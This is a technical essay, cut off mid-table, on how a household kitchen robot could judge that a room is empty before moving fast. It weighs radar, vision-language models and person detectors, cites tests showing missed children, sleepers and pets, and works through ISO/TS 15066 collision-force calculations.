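Safety radar mainly detects movement, so a clear reading usually means only that nothing is moving. This is useful in a kitchen, because chairs don't trigger the sensor, but it seems that the radar would miss a sleeping person. *Functioning principles*, a description of the LBK radar system by the distributor Allied Automation, says the sensor can detect people who keep still by the small movements of their breathing. LBK is certified to PL d.

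Radar can also detect objects behind plastic or wood, according to Texas Instruments (2025), which makes radar chips. A child behind a wooden cupboard might therefore be detectable, though not one behind a metal oven. Texas Instruments reports that a separate specification for radar protective devices, IEC TS 61496-5, includes tests for interference from objects inside and outside the detection zone.

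However, LBK doesn't try to detect breathing all the time. While the machine runs, its access protection function detects people coming in, with lower sensitivity and with static objects excluded. Once the machine has stopped, its restart prevention function keeps it from starting while someone is still inside. Inxpect (2023), which makes LBK, specifies access detection for another of its radar systems, the SRE 200 Series, at movement speeds between 0.1 and 1.6 metres per second in fixed installations. A breathing chest moves far more slowly than that, and a running child can move faster.

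The SRE 200 also has a signal for static objects. Unlike the scanner's outputs, it switches on when the radar detects a static object and off when there is none, so a cut cable would look the same as "no static object". Inxpect classes a single output of this kind as not safe. A designer could use it for information, but not to let the robot speed up.

For the kitchen robot, restart prevention is the closest thing to a certified judgment that the room is empty. The arm would stop and stay still, so that its own movement didn't register, while the radar checked the room for movement as slight as breathing. Fast mode would begin only if the radar found none, and access protection would then monitor for anyone coming in. A curtain in a draught or a dog in its basket could keep the robot slow. The SRE 200's 5-metre sensors cover at most 20 degrees vertically, a band about a metre high at a distance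 of 3 metres, so one sensor would not check the whole room.

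## How a vision-language model decides that a room is empty

A VLM would have to judge from images whether the room is empty, while the radar's restart prevention uses movement. To get from camera images to a speed command, software chooses the views, turns each image into numbers, adds a question, reads the VLM's answer and compares it with a limit. An error at any step can make the system miss a person, and a better model corrects only some of these errors.

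### From the camera to the tokens

The kitchen robot's only camera captures nothing beside or behind it, and the counter hides whatever is on its far side. A picture of the counter with someone crouching behind it can be identical to a picture of the counter alone, and in that case no model can tell from the image whether anyone is there.

The software then shrinks the image to the size the model accepts and cuts it into square patches. In one common design, the image is 384 by 384 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, which gives 27 rows of 27 patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a token, here a list of numbers describing the patch and its surroundings. The language model receives these tokens along with the tokens for the question.

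Shrinking the image can remove a small or distant person. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a typical surveillance camera records 187.5 pixels per metre at a distance of 5.4 metres. At that resolution, a 20-centimetre foot sticking out from behind the counter would span about 37 pixels. If the software shrinks the image from 1,920 pixels wide to 384, the foot spans seven or eight pixels, about half a patch. Many models divide a large image into tiles to keep more detail, but the extra tokens take time to process.

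Yee and colleagues tested how distance affects the detection of people, using computer-generated outdoor scenes that each contained one person. They told 17 VLMs to answer 1 if a person was visible and 0 if not, and ran the detector YOLO11x on the same images. The table gives the share of people that four of the models found in daylight.

| Model | 5.4 m | 10.8 m | 23 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
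| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| YOLO11x (detector) | 95.1% | 85.4% | 53.5% |
| SmolVLM2, 256 million parameters | 9.9% | 8.5% | 7.8% |

SmolVLM2 is as small as the model that described a scene in 150 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin, and it missed nine out of ten people at the shortest distance. Training it specifically to judge whether a room is empty might help a great deal, but a designer can't assume that a model fast enough for the robot also finds people.

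A model that always answered 1 would have scored 100% in daylight. One version of Gemma 3 came close, finding at least 99.9% of people at every distance. On dark images its accuracy was 86%, but its macro-F1 was only 52%. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible answers. The low macro-F1 suggests that this version answered 1 almost regardless of the image.

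For the dark images, Yee and colleagues counted 0 people as the correct answer whenever a human could not make out the person standing there. This is a fair way to test a model's vision, but a robot that acted on that answer would speed up near a person.

### Wording the question

An engineer could ask the model to describe the scene and then check whether the description mentions any people. *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) found that this would cause many false alarms. In the study, 22 open models wrote one-sentence captions for 664 images without people. The models mentioned a person in 48.8% of the captions, compared with 12.5% for human writers. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are much newer than the models in the table, mentioned a person in more than half of theirs.

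The model typically wrote that "someone" was doing whatever the objects suggested. It did this far more often with tableware, tools and devices than with animals or plants, so it is likely to do it in a kitchen. But the instructions were to give a "best guess of what might be happening", which encouraged guesswork. The captions don't show how the same models would answer if asked directly whether a person is visible.

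Madinei and colleagues then trained the open models not to mention people who were absent. In the 14 models that had not helped to produce the training data, mentions of a person in empty scenes fell from 46% to 10%. Across all 22 models, mentions of people who were in the picture also fell, by 1.2 percentage points. That hardly matters for captions, but missing more people is dangerous for a robot. A designer who trains a model to give fewer false alarms has to measure again how often it misses people.

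A model's expectations can override what is in the image, even when the question is specific. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on familiar objects that were missing an expected part. The models often reported the part as visible, sometimes even when an external tool gave evidence to the contrary. Extra reasoning helped little, though Guo and colleagues describe their test as small and exploratory.

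A vision-language model hallucinates when it reports something that isn't there, and researchers have built many tests for this. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) uses two of them, POPE and R-Bench, which check whether a model correctly reports the presence or absence of objects and relations. For the robot, a hallucinated person is only a false alarm. It is more dangerous for the model to miss a real person in a place where its training gives it little reason to expect one, such as the cupboard under a sink. A low hallucination rate doesn't show how often this happens.

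Vision-language models also have trouble with negation. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of their training captions contain negation, presumably because people seldom write captions about what a photograph lacks. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leading models performed near chance on questions involving negation and tended to treat negative statements as positive.

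Much of this research concerns models that only score how well a caption matches an image. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) studies models that answer questions, and attributes some of their errors to misreading a negated question, which can happen even when the model recognizes everything in the image. The paper reports that a different way of prompting improves the answers without retraining.

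The question "Is any part of a person visible?" avoids the negation implied in "Is the room free of people?" The wording also matters if a model says yes too often, because this bias causes false alarms with the first question but missed people with the second.

A question to the VLM can also assume that a person is present, which is what the robot needs to find out. *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs* (Veeramani, Kisil and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that uses a VLM in a chemistry laboratory. After a detector finds a person, the software asks the VLM whether "the human" is blocking the path or using the equipment. If the detector misses someone, the VLM never receives the question.

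The untrained VLM got both answers right in 20% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario. Training on images from the laboratory raised this to between 88% and 94%. Adding measured distances to the question lowered accuracy in two of the three scenarios, to 70% and 82%, because the model often handled the longer prompt poorly. Veeramani and colleagues themselves posed as the chemists, so the higher scores may not hold for other people and rooms.

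### From an answer to a speed

A language model doesn't produce "yes" or "no" directly. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If only "yes" and "no" count, and their scores are y and n, the probability of "yes" is:

p = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

Suppose the model is asked whether any part of a person is visible, and the scores are 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no". Then p, the probability of "yes", is 0.047. Software that picks the more likely word would choose "no" and let the robot speed up. A designer could instead require p to be below 0.01 before selecting fast mode, and the room would then be treated as occupied. A stricter limit means fewer missed people and more false alarms. It can't help with a person who is completely hidden, because nothing in the image raises the score for "yes".

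A value of 0.047 is a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 4.7% of the images with that value contain a person. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) checked whether three open models were more confident when they were right, in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. With camera images alone, the correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. For InternVL it was about −0.5 when the model received 26 to 32 images at a time, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A limit that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, or for the same model with more images.

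A person detector applies its threshold to each box separately and discards those that score too low. If the threshold is 0.30, a foot that scores 0.29 leaves the same empty list as a bare floor. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), which concerns detectors that take a written description, therefore reads too much into a missing box when it interprets it as the model's determination that nothing in the image matches. The designer can log the discarded boxes to see where the near misses were, which isn't possible with a bare "no" from a VLM.

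Lowering the threshold finds more people but makes each box less informative. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a robot had to judge whether an object was in clear view or hidden behind something. At settings meant to keep nearly all visible objects, the detector Grounding DINO reported a clear view in 85% of the most heavily blocked scenes, and OWLv2 did so in 95%. Neither the boxes nor their scores reliably showed that something was in the way.

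### Not visible and not there

Even if a VLM is right that no person is visible, someone could be hidden by furniture or outside the camera's view. The room is sure to be empty only if anyone in it would appear in the image, and the VLM's "no" doesn't establish that.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Say that 20% of the people in the kitchen are completely hidden from the camera, and that the model finds 99% of the others. The share it misses is:

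0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208

When someone is in the kitchen, the model wrongly answers "no" to 20.8% of queries, and a perfect model would reduce this only to 20%. If someone is there for one query in ten, and the model never gives a false alarm, about one "no" in 44 is wrong.

A designer could supply the missing condition by mapping the room with a depth camera and marking each part as clear, filled by an object, or unseen. The robot could speed up only if no unseen part were large enough to hold a person. In most kitchens, the larger cupboards and the space behind the counter would fail that test.

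The software also needs an answer other than yes and no. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a robot that uses a VLM to answer questions such as "Is the drawer empty?" and records each answer as known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about visibility, lets models abstain and give a reason, such as an object blocking the view or something outside the frame. For the kitchen image, a model should abstain on "no person is in the room" even though "no person is visible" could be true.

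People often ask robots questions that the available images can't answer. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people wrote questions about videos of indoor spaces, and the right response to about 32% of the 500 questions reviewed was to abstain. A kitchen with one camera is an extreme case, because a person could nearly always be hidden from view. A model that abstained whenever this was possible would keep the robot in slow mode nearly all the time.

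Memory helps if the camera recorded the person earlier. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) gives the example of a bed that is visible in only the first two of eight frames. The frames show that the bed left the camera's view, but not that it left the room. Similarly, software that tracks people could keep the kitchen marked as occupied after someone walks behind the counter, until it records them leaving. But tracking depends on detection, as *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) points out, so it can't account for someone the detector never found.

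A model might also infer a hidden person from clues, such as a shadow or an open cupboard door. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) tested whether models could identify hidden road users from visual cues in driving scenes. Small models trained for the task did better than larger models without that training, which suggests that models can learn to guess what is hidden when something is. The robot would also need the model to recognize when no one is hidden. The study can't test this, because it only used scenes in which at least one road user was hidden and would have changed the car's route.

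### Tests with robots and people

No published test appears to measure how often models wrongly judge a furnished room to be free of people and to include cases where the people are hidden. The surveillance study used the most similar setting, since it measured occupancy in real indoor video, but it did so to control building systems. Yee and colleagues asked the most similar question, but their scenes were outdoors and each had a person as its main subject. The most detailed tests with robots concern collisions and warnings.

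*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces one such test, TouchSafeBench. It uses 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person move around or rearrange objects in the same indoor space. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Wang and colleagues then cut the episodes into clips of three moments each and used 450 clips for each of two tasks. In the contact task, the model has to decide whether the robot is operating safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the warning task, it has to decide whether either kind of contact is about to happen. In the warning clips that precede contact, the robot touches the person within 0.17 to 0.67 seconds, or its surroundings within about a second. In both tasks, each of the three possible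 answers is correct for a third of the clips.

The test covered three models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics. One human expert judged the same kind of clips. The basic views came from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and the extra views from two external cameras. The table gives macro-F1 with colour images.

| | Contact, basic views | Contact, extra views | Warning, basic views | Warning, extra views |
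|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 51.2% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6% | 46.3% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Human expert | 58.3% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 75.3% |

GPT-5.5's 56.2% was the best result on either task. Wang and colleagues also tried depth images in several forms, but these gave no consistent advantage, although Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the best warning score, 51.2%, with colour-coded depth. The extra views helped the human expert most, but the expert judged the two sets of views in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of that gain.

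The models were better at recognizing safety than danger. In the contact task, averaged over models and types of image, they correctly classified more than three quarters of the safe clips, but only 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching the person and 21% of those showing contact with furniture or walls. In the warning task, GPT-5.5 with the extra views raised an alarm in 74% of the clips where the robot came close to the person without touching, while the human did so in 22%.

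Replacing the images with a map of the robot's and the person's movements cut these false alarms to between 6% and 34%. But a real robot would first need a system to detect and track the person before it could use such a map.

Every episode in TouchSafeBench has a person in it, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognize an empty room. A model could judge contact badly and still report reliably whether anyone is present. The results are more direct evidence against using a VLM to measure the distances that full SSM needs.

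A smaller test on real recordings supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 had to judge whether a robot was within a metre of a person, and 52% of its answers were correct, about the same as guessing. Its distance estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured distances. In 6 of the 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 metres from the person, the model estimated the distance at less than 1 metre.

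Farooq and colleagues studied warnings with a much larger set of real data, 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of robots moving indoors and through outdoor crowds. They labelled each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly according to the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, received between 2 and 32 recent images. Half of the tests also included the robot's movement data and laser distance readings. This made 96 combinations of model, input and number of images.

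Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy, 73.4%. Always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%, because 24,996 of the frames were safe. None of the 96 combinations recognized more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). The models had no training for the task, and the prompt did not include the distance limits used to label the frames. They may have called some unsafe frames "potentially unsafe", which could still be enough to slow a robot.

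Farooq and colleagues therefore also counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked whether one came before each of 86 unsafe events. The best versions of InternVL gave a warning before 84 of them. But a model that warned all the time would give one before every event, and these versions classified only 54% to 57% of the frames correctly. Most warnings came too early, and no version gave more than 19 at a useful time, meaning early enough for the robot to stop but no more than five seconds earlier than necessary.

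Locating a person and judging the danger also seem to be separate abilities. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026), three models used images from a robot's camera to rate the danger to people, and overall they scored close to random guessing. Only a Qwen model drew boxes that closely matched people's true positions, and its boxes were about as accurate when it missed a high danger as when it recognized one.

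Newer models may do better on all these tests. The only results here for the newest models are the captions that Madinei and colleagues collected, and those don't measure how often the models fail to detect people.

### Asking again, or looking from elsewhere

If a model misses 1% of visible people, asking it three times would reduce the misses to one in a million only if the three errors were independent. When the software always picks the most likely word, the same image and question normally produce the same answer each time. Picking words at random according to their probabilities adds some variation, but the model still starts from the same image.

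Wang and colleagues found that asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer barely changed its accuracy. They showed GPT-5.5 the same 120 contact clips three times, and all three answers agreed on 83% of the clips. Single runs averaged 45.3% accuracy, while the majority answer scored 44.2%. In the warning task, the majority answer was 0.3 percentage points better than the average run. Rewording the question or swapping the answer letters produced no significant improvement either.

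A new image can help if the person or the camera has moved. A second model may detect a visible foot that the first one missed, but it receives the same image, so it can't see someone hidden behind the counter either. In the invented kitchen, with three fully independent queries, the model would detect nearly all the visible people but still miss the 20% who are hidden.

A second camera on the other side of the counter could show people the first one can't see. If it reduced the share of hidden people from 20% to 2%, and the model still found 99% of those in view, a single judgment based on both views would miss about 3% of people. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* also supports taking another view when something may be blocking the first. In TouchSafeBench, the extra views raised GPT-5.5's F1 for contact with the person from 61.5% to 72.6%,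 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.0% to 68.2%.

Gemini Robotics-ER did worse with the extra views, so a model doesn't necessarily combine several images well. The software could instead ask the model about each view separately and keep the robot slow if the model reports a person in any of them. The false alarms from all the cameras would then add up, and the judgment would be only as recent as the oldest image.

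## Children, sleeping people and pets: how they are missed and how they are hurt

Extra cameras leave fewer people hidden behind furniture. But models also miss people in plain view, and they miss children and people near the floor more often than standing adults. An average miss rate doesn't show this difference, because most people in test images are standing adults. Homes have a different mix of people, some of whom a robot arm can injure more easily than a factory worker.

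### A child at the counter

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared how often eight detectors missed children and adults in images from cameras on cars. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. The detectors are several generations old, so their miss rates are out of date. The table gives the results for five of them and the average for all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
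|---|---:|---:|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

In relative terms, the gap between children and adults was widest for the best detectors. Faster RCNN missed a quarter of the children, five times its miss rate for adults, while PRNet, the worst of the eight, missed children 1.4 times as often as adults. Only about 3% of the labelled people were children, so a buyer who saw only Faster RCNN's overall miss rate, which works out at about 5.9%, would not guess how often it missed them.

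These children were all in plain view, since Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults. However, the scoring was stricter than a robot needs. A detector's box had to overlap the true one by more than half, so a box around only a child's head counted as a miss, even though it would have been enough to keep the arm slow.

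Li and colleagues suspect that size explains much of the gap, because children fill fewer pixels. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that all 24 of the best methods it compared had higher miss rates for children than for adults. It also suggested other causes. Street photographs contain few children, partly because children are at school during working hours. Children also run, play and bend down to pick things up, so their outlines vary more.

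Size probably matters less in a kitchen, where a child three metres from the camera still fills a good part of the image. The rarity of children in the training data could matter more. A company that trains its detector on images from factories and warehouses will have hardly any images of children, because those sites keep them out. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) points out that standard image collections also lack age labels, without which a developer can't calculate the miss rate for children.

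Furniture also hides a larger share of a child than of an adult. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and 2 metres from the far edge of a counter 90 centimetres high. The line of sight over that edge drops another 15 centimetres in the next half metre, so the counter hides everything below 75 centimetres at that point. The camera would capture only the top 20 centimetres of a three-year-old 95 centimetres tall standing there, roughly the head, but 95 centimetres of an adult 1.7 metres tall. It would not capture a sitting child at all.

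Person detectors can miss people whose bodies are mostly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians, using existing human labels of which joints were visible or hidden. With a minimum score of 0.25, the detector ALFNet missed people about 28 percentage points more often when their left knee was hidden, but only about 5 points more often when their left eye was. For the most reliable detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN, the differences were about 7 and 2 points. People with hidden legs often have other parts hidden too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the legs, but they suggest that a child with only their face showing above the counter is harder to detect than an adult whose face is turned away.

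It would be safer to choose the slow speed for the smallest person who might be in the house and apply it to everybody than to add a rule that keeps the robot slow whenever the model recognizes a child. Such a rule requires the model to tell children from adults, which is harder than finding people. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, tested three tools on 10,000 captioned images, and the best one recognized 75.3% of the images that showed a child.

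If the model misses a child, the arm is likely to hit a more vulnerable part of the body than it would on an adult. An arm working just above a 90-centimetre counter is level with an adult's waist but a three-year-old's forehead. A toddler may also come round the counter to see what the robot is doing and, with no training in keeping clear of it, may reach for whatever the gripper is holding.

### A person asleep under a blanket

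A sleeping person lacks most of the cues that a detector learns. The body is horizontal and hardly moves, and a blanket hides its outline. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) reports that about 85% of the people in COCO, a photo collection used to train many detectors, are upright.

To test detectors without the outline of a standing body, Ono laid clothes on the ground in other shapes, imitating disaster victims. The best of five YOLOv5 detectors had an average precision of 0.98 in ordinary scenes and 0.54 on the clothes. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more people and draws fewer false boxes. The detectors often labelled the clothes as something else, such as a dog or a kite. Nobody was inside the clothes, so "not a person" was in a sense correct, but a camera pointed at a sleeper under a duvet also records mostly cloth.

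Odd postures alone reduced detection less. Ono also filmed himself in rapidly changing, extreme postures, and the largest YOLOv5 model still scored 0.98. The smallest scored 0.76, down from 0.86 in ordinary scenes. A robot with little computing power would be more likely to use the smallest model.

In simulated building sites, a person detector missed more people who were kneeling or bending than people who were standing. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 scenes for *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, first with every figure upright, then with the same figures in the same places but in postures taken from site footage. A YOLO11 detector found 54.6% of the upright figures and about 17 percentage points fewer in the other postures. Part of the drop came from size, since a crouching person is shorter. But in a subset of 130 figures, a gap of 18 or 25 points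 remained after the heights were matched, depending on which figures were resized. The detector had trained on only 200 construction images, which may be why it missed so many standing people too. No figure lay flat, so the gap for sleeping people could be larger.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that developers can unintentionally make such postures rarer in training data. The team's software estimates where each person's joints are and discards uncertain estimates to keep the data clean. Kneeling and bent people passed this filter about a quarter to two thirds as often as others, depending on how the researchers identified the posture. They made up about 2% of the remaining data. More footage would not fix this, because the filter would discard much of it too.

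An ordinary colour camera may be the wrong instrument for detecting sleepers under covers. *Simultaneously-Collected Multimodal Lying Pose Dataset* (2020) recorded 102 people in bed in a home setting, with no cover, a thin sheet and a thick blanket, using colour, thermal and depth cameras and a pressure mat. *In-Bed Human Pose Estimation from Unseen and Privacy-Preserving Image Domains* (2021) trained a model on these recordings but left out the colour images of covered people as "less informative". Using thermal images, the model placed more than 90% of joints correctly across all three conditions, so enough heat evidently got through the covers to show how a person was lying.

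A colour camera can detect a person under a blanket when the developers have considered blankets. *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly* (2017) describes a system that recognized a blanket-covered person on the ground, though this was a single example and the system was built to look for people on the floor.

A person can still be missed in thermal images, because someone has to interpret them. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, gave short thermal clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked whether a person had collapsed. The model recognized 69% of falls staged in a laboratory by people whose recordings were not used to write the prompt. One sentence in the prompt stated that a person who goes out of view, for instance by dropping behind furniture, has not fallen. Without that sentence, the model recognized 83%. In an occupied bedroom, removing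 the sentence raised the number of falls recognized from 4 to all 9 that the camera could see, but the model then also reported falls when people lay down on purpose.

The question was about falls, so the results don't give a miss rate for sleepers, but they are relevant to how an engineer should word the robot's question. The sentence meant to prevent false alarms caused the model to dismiss people it should have reported. An instruction such as "ignore piles of bedding" could make it dismiss someone asleep. People who lie down also tend to end up outside the camera's view. After Junca and Junca moved the camera to a lower position behind the bed, all 17 falls that they staged on two later days ended out of its view.

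Sensors that respond to movement have trouble with sleeping people for a different reason. A person lying still returns only weak radar reflections, which the background can mask, according to *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026). *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (2026) compared three methods of processing radar data with three volunteers. The methods detected a person lying on the floor between 64% and 95% of the time, and they did worst on sofas, where people nap. These were low-cost radars, not the certified kind that checks for breathing before a restart.

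The robot could call out before speeding up, as a careful operator does at the gate of a fenced cell. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that makes a similar check on older people. If it detects someone lying down or with closed eyes, it asks whether they are all right and starts an emergency procedure after 60 seconds without a reply. A sleeper may not hear the question, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The result would be a false alarm, because that robot treats silence as a sign of trouble, but the kitchen robot would treat silence as evidence that the room is empty and put the sleeper in danger.

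A tidying robot also has a reason to approach the sleeper. If the model mistakes someone asleep under a blanket for a heap of laundry, the robot may reach down to pick up the blanket or put something on top of it. The arm could then press the sleeper against the sofa cushion or floor beneath them.

### Why car makers look for breathing

Cars already have systems designed to detect small, covered, motionless people, because children die when adults leave them in hot cars. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes two kinds. Indirect sensing infers that a child may be present from events such as a rear door opening before the journey, or from pressure on a seat. Direct sensing, as defined in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026), detects a human by "tracking heartbeat, respiration, movement, or any other sign of life".

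Since 2025, Euro NCAP has awarded points for child presence detection (CPD) only to direct sensing. Its *CPD Test and Assessment Protocol* (2024) notes that indirect sensing does not distinguish living people from objects. Indirect sensing can also fail when a child doesn't enter the car in the expected sequence, such as by climbing into an unlocked parked car, which the current protocol covers separately. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, the share of tested cars with direct sensing rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while the share with indirect sensing fell from 46% to 27%.

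A beam across the kitchen door senses people indirectly, because the software has to infer from crossings whether anyone is in the room. A sensor that checks the room for breathing doesn't need a record of crossings. A single camera image is between the two, because it can show a child's shape but not whether the shape is breathing.

Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) includes test cases close to what a home robot would need to handle. The hardest is usually a newborn asleep under a blanket in a rear-facing seat with the sunshade up, where the only movement is the chest, at 30 breaths a minute. Another is a three-year-old kneeling in the footwell. Manufacturers that use machine learning must describe their training samples and show that these include children from newborn to six years old. Camera systems must work by day and by night. A system that fails to respond correctly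 in any defined case scores nothing.

In August 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested several child-warning systems for cars, using dummies that imitate movement. n-tv's *ADAC testet Kinder-Warnsysteme* (2026) reported that the systems generally worked well but had a weakness with newborns. A parked car is also easier to search than a kitchen, because it is small, the engineers know where the seats are, and the system may take up to 15 seconds after the doors lock to give a warning.

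Euro NCAP's scheme is a consumer rating, not a law, and lawmakers have not settled on direct sensing. A draft United Nations regulation for cars and vans would accept either direct sensing or a category called "in-direct plus" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft UN Regulation for approval of M1 and N1 vehicles*, 2026). The car suppliers' association CLEPA wants the rule to specify performance instead of a type of sensor, but it considers systems based on door openings insufficient on their own (GlobalAutoRegs, *Input for deliberations on Children Left in Light Vehicles*, 2026). The first version of a parallel regulation for buses will cover only physical inspection (GlobalAutoRegs, *Children Left in Vehicles*, 2026).

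### A pet in a room without people

If a cat is asleep on the counter, a model that reports no person is correct, and the arm may hit the cat at full speed. Better detection of people would not prevent this. The designer has to decide to protect animals too, and ask the model whether any are present.

Asking the model about animals would also protect people. Ono's detectors sometimes labelled heaps of clothing as dogs, and a person under a blanket could be mislabelled the same way. A robot that slows down for dogs would then still slow down for that person. However, it would spend more time in slow mode, especially in a household with a dog.

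Safeguards meant for people also miss pets. A scanner beam 30 centimetres above the floor passes over most cats and many dogs, and a cat can jump from the floor to the counter faster than a slow model can respond. A moving gripper may attract a cat. An owner tired of the delays caused by the animal check could switch it off. Cars have a comparable problem with "pet modes", which keep the cabin comfortable for a waiting dog. Euro NCAP checks that these modes don't inadvertently disable child detection.

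The clearest tests with animals come from *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), in which Rasmussen and colleagues ran robotic lawn mowers into dead hedgehogs. None of the mowers detected a hedgehog before touching it, and none detected the smallest young ones even on contact. Some models left the bodies undamaged while others cut them badly, which suggests that the design of the blades and housing can protect an animal that the sensors miss. Soft padding on a household robot arm would offer similar protection.

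The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property, but its definitions don't specify when protecting an animal is appropriate. Domestic animals would include a kitten but not a wild hedgehog of the same size. The regulation also excludes many household appliances.

### How hard the arm hits

A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². If the arm and its load have an effective mass of 10 kilograms, they carry 0.3 joules in slow mode, at 0.25 metres per second, and 5 joules in fast mode, at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second they would carry 20 joules. A 10-kilogram weight would gain the same energies by falling 3 millimetres, 5 centimetres and 20 centimetres respectively.

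Energy alone doesn't determine the injury, because the body part may move away and because soft tissue spreads the force over time. ISO/TS 15066 therefore models the body part as a mass on a spring. The energy that goes into the spring is:

E = ½ × μ × v², where 1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR

Here v is the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, mH is the effective mass of the body part, and mR is the effective mass of the robot, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. A spring of stiffness k stores F²/2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and from it the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit Fmax:

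F = v × √(μk)

vmax = Fmax / √(μk)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure. For a brief blow, the limit is twice as high, 280 newtons. With a 10-kilogram robot, μ is 8 kilograms, and in units of metres the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre:

vmax = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

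In slow mode, an arm that hits an adult's chest exerts a peak force of about 112 newtons, well within the force limit. In fast mode the peak is about 447 newtons, 1.6 times the limit. A separate pressure limit can require a lower speed if the contact area is small, for example when the gripper is holding a fork.

The head tolerates far less force. ISO/TS 15066 gives the forehead a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. It lists 130 newtons for sustained pressure and allows no more for a blow, because it does not treat blows to the head as acceptable. By the same formula, an unpadded arm would reach 130 newtons at about 0.19 metres per second, so even in slow mode it could exceed that figure, with a force of about 170 newtons. The three-year-old whose forehead is level with the arm could be hit this hard. Padding would reduce the force by making the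 contact less stiff.

A child who runs into the arm adds energy to the collision. If a 15-kilogram child runs at 3 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, they collide at a relative speed of 4 metres per second. Using the child's whole mass, μ is 6 kilograms and the energy is 48 joules. Slow mode would reduce this to 32 joules, and a complete stop to 27. A child can still be hurt by running into a stationary metal arm, so the arm also needs rounded edges and padding.

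### A free blow and a clamped body

ISO calls contact transient if the body part can recoil and quasi-static if the robot can clamp it. An adult in the middle of the kitchen can recoil when the arm bumps them, but a person asleep on the floor or a child between the arm and a cupboard can't.

In a free blow, part of the energy goes into pushing the body away. A clamped body part can't move away, so the spring absorbs all of the arm's energy, and the formula uses the robot's full 10 kilograms in place of μ. The table uses the adult chest from the example.

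| Speed | Kinetic energy | Peak force, free blow | Peak force, clamped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.3 J | 112 N | 125 N |
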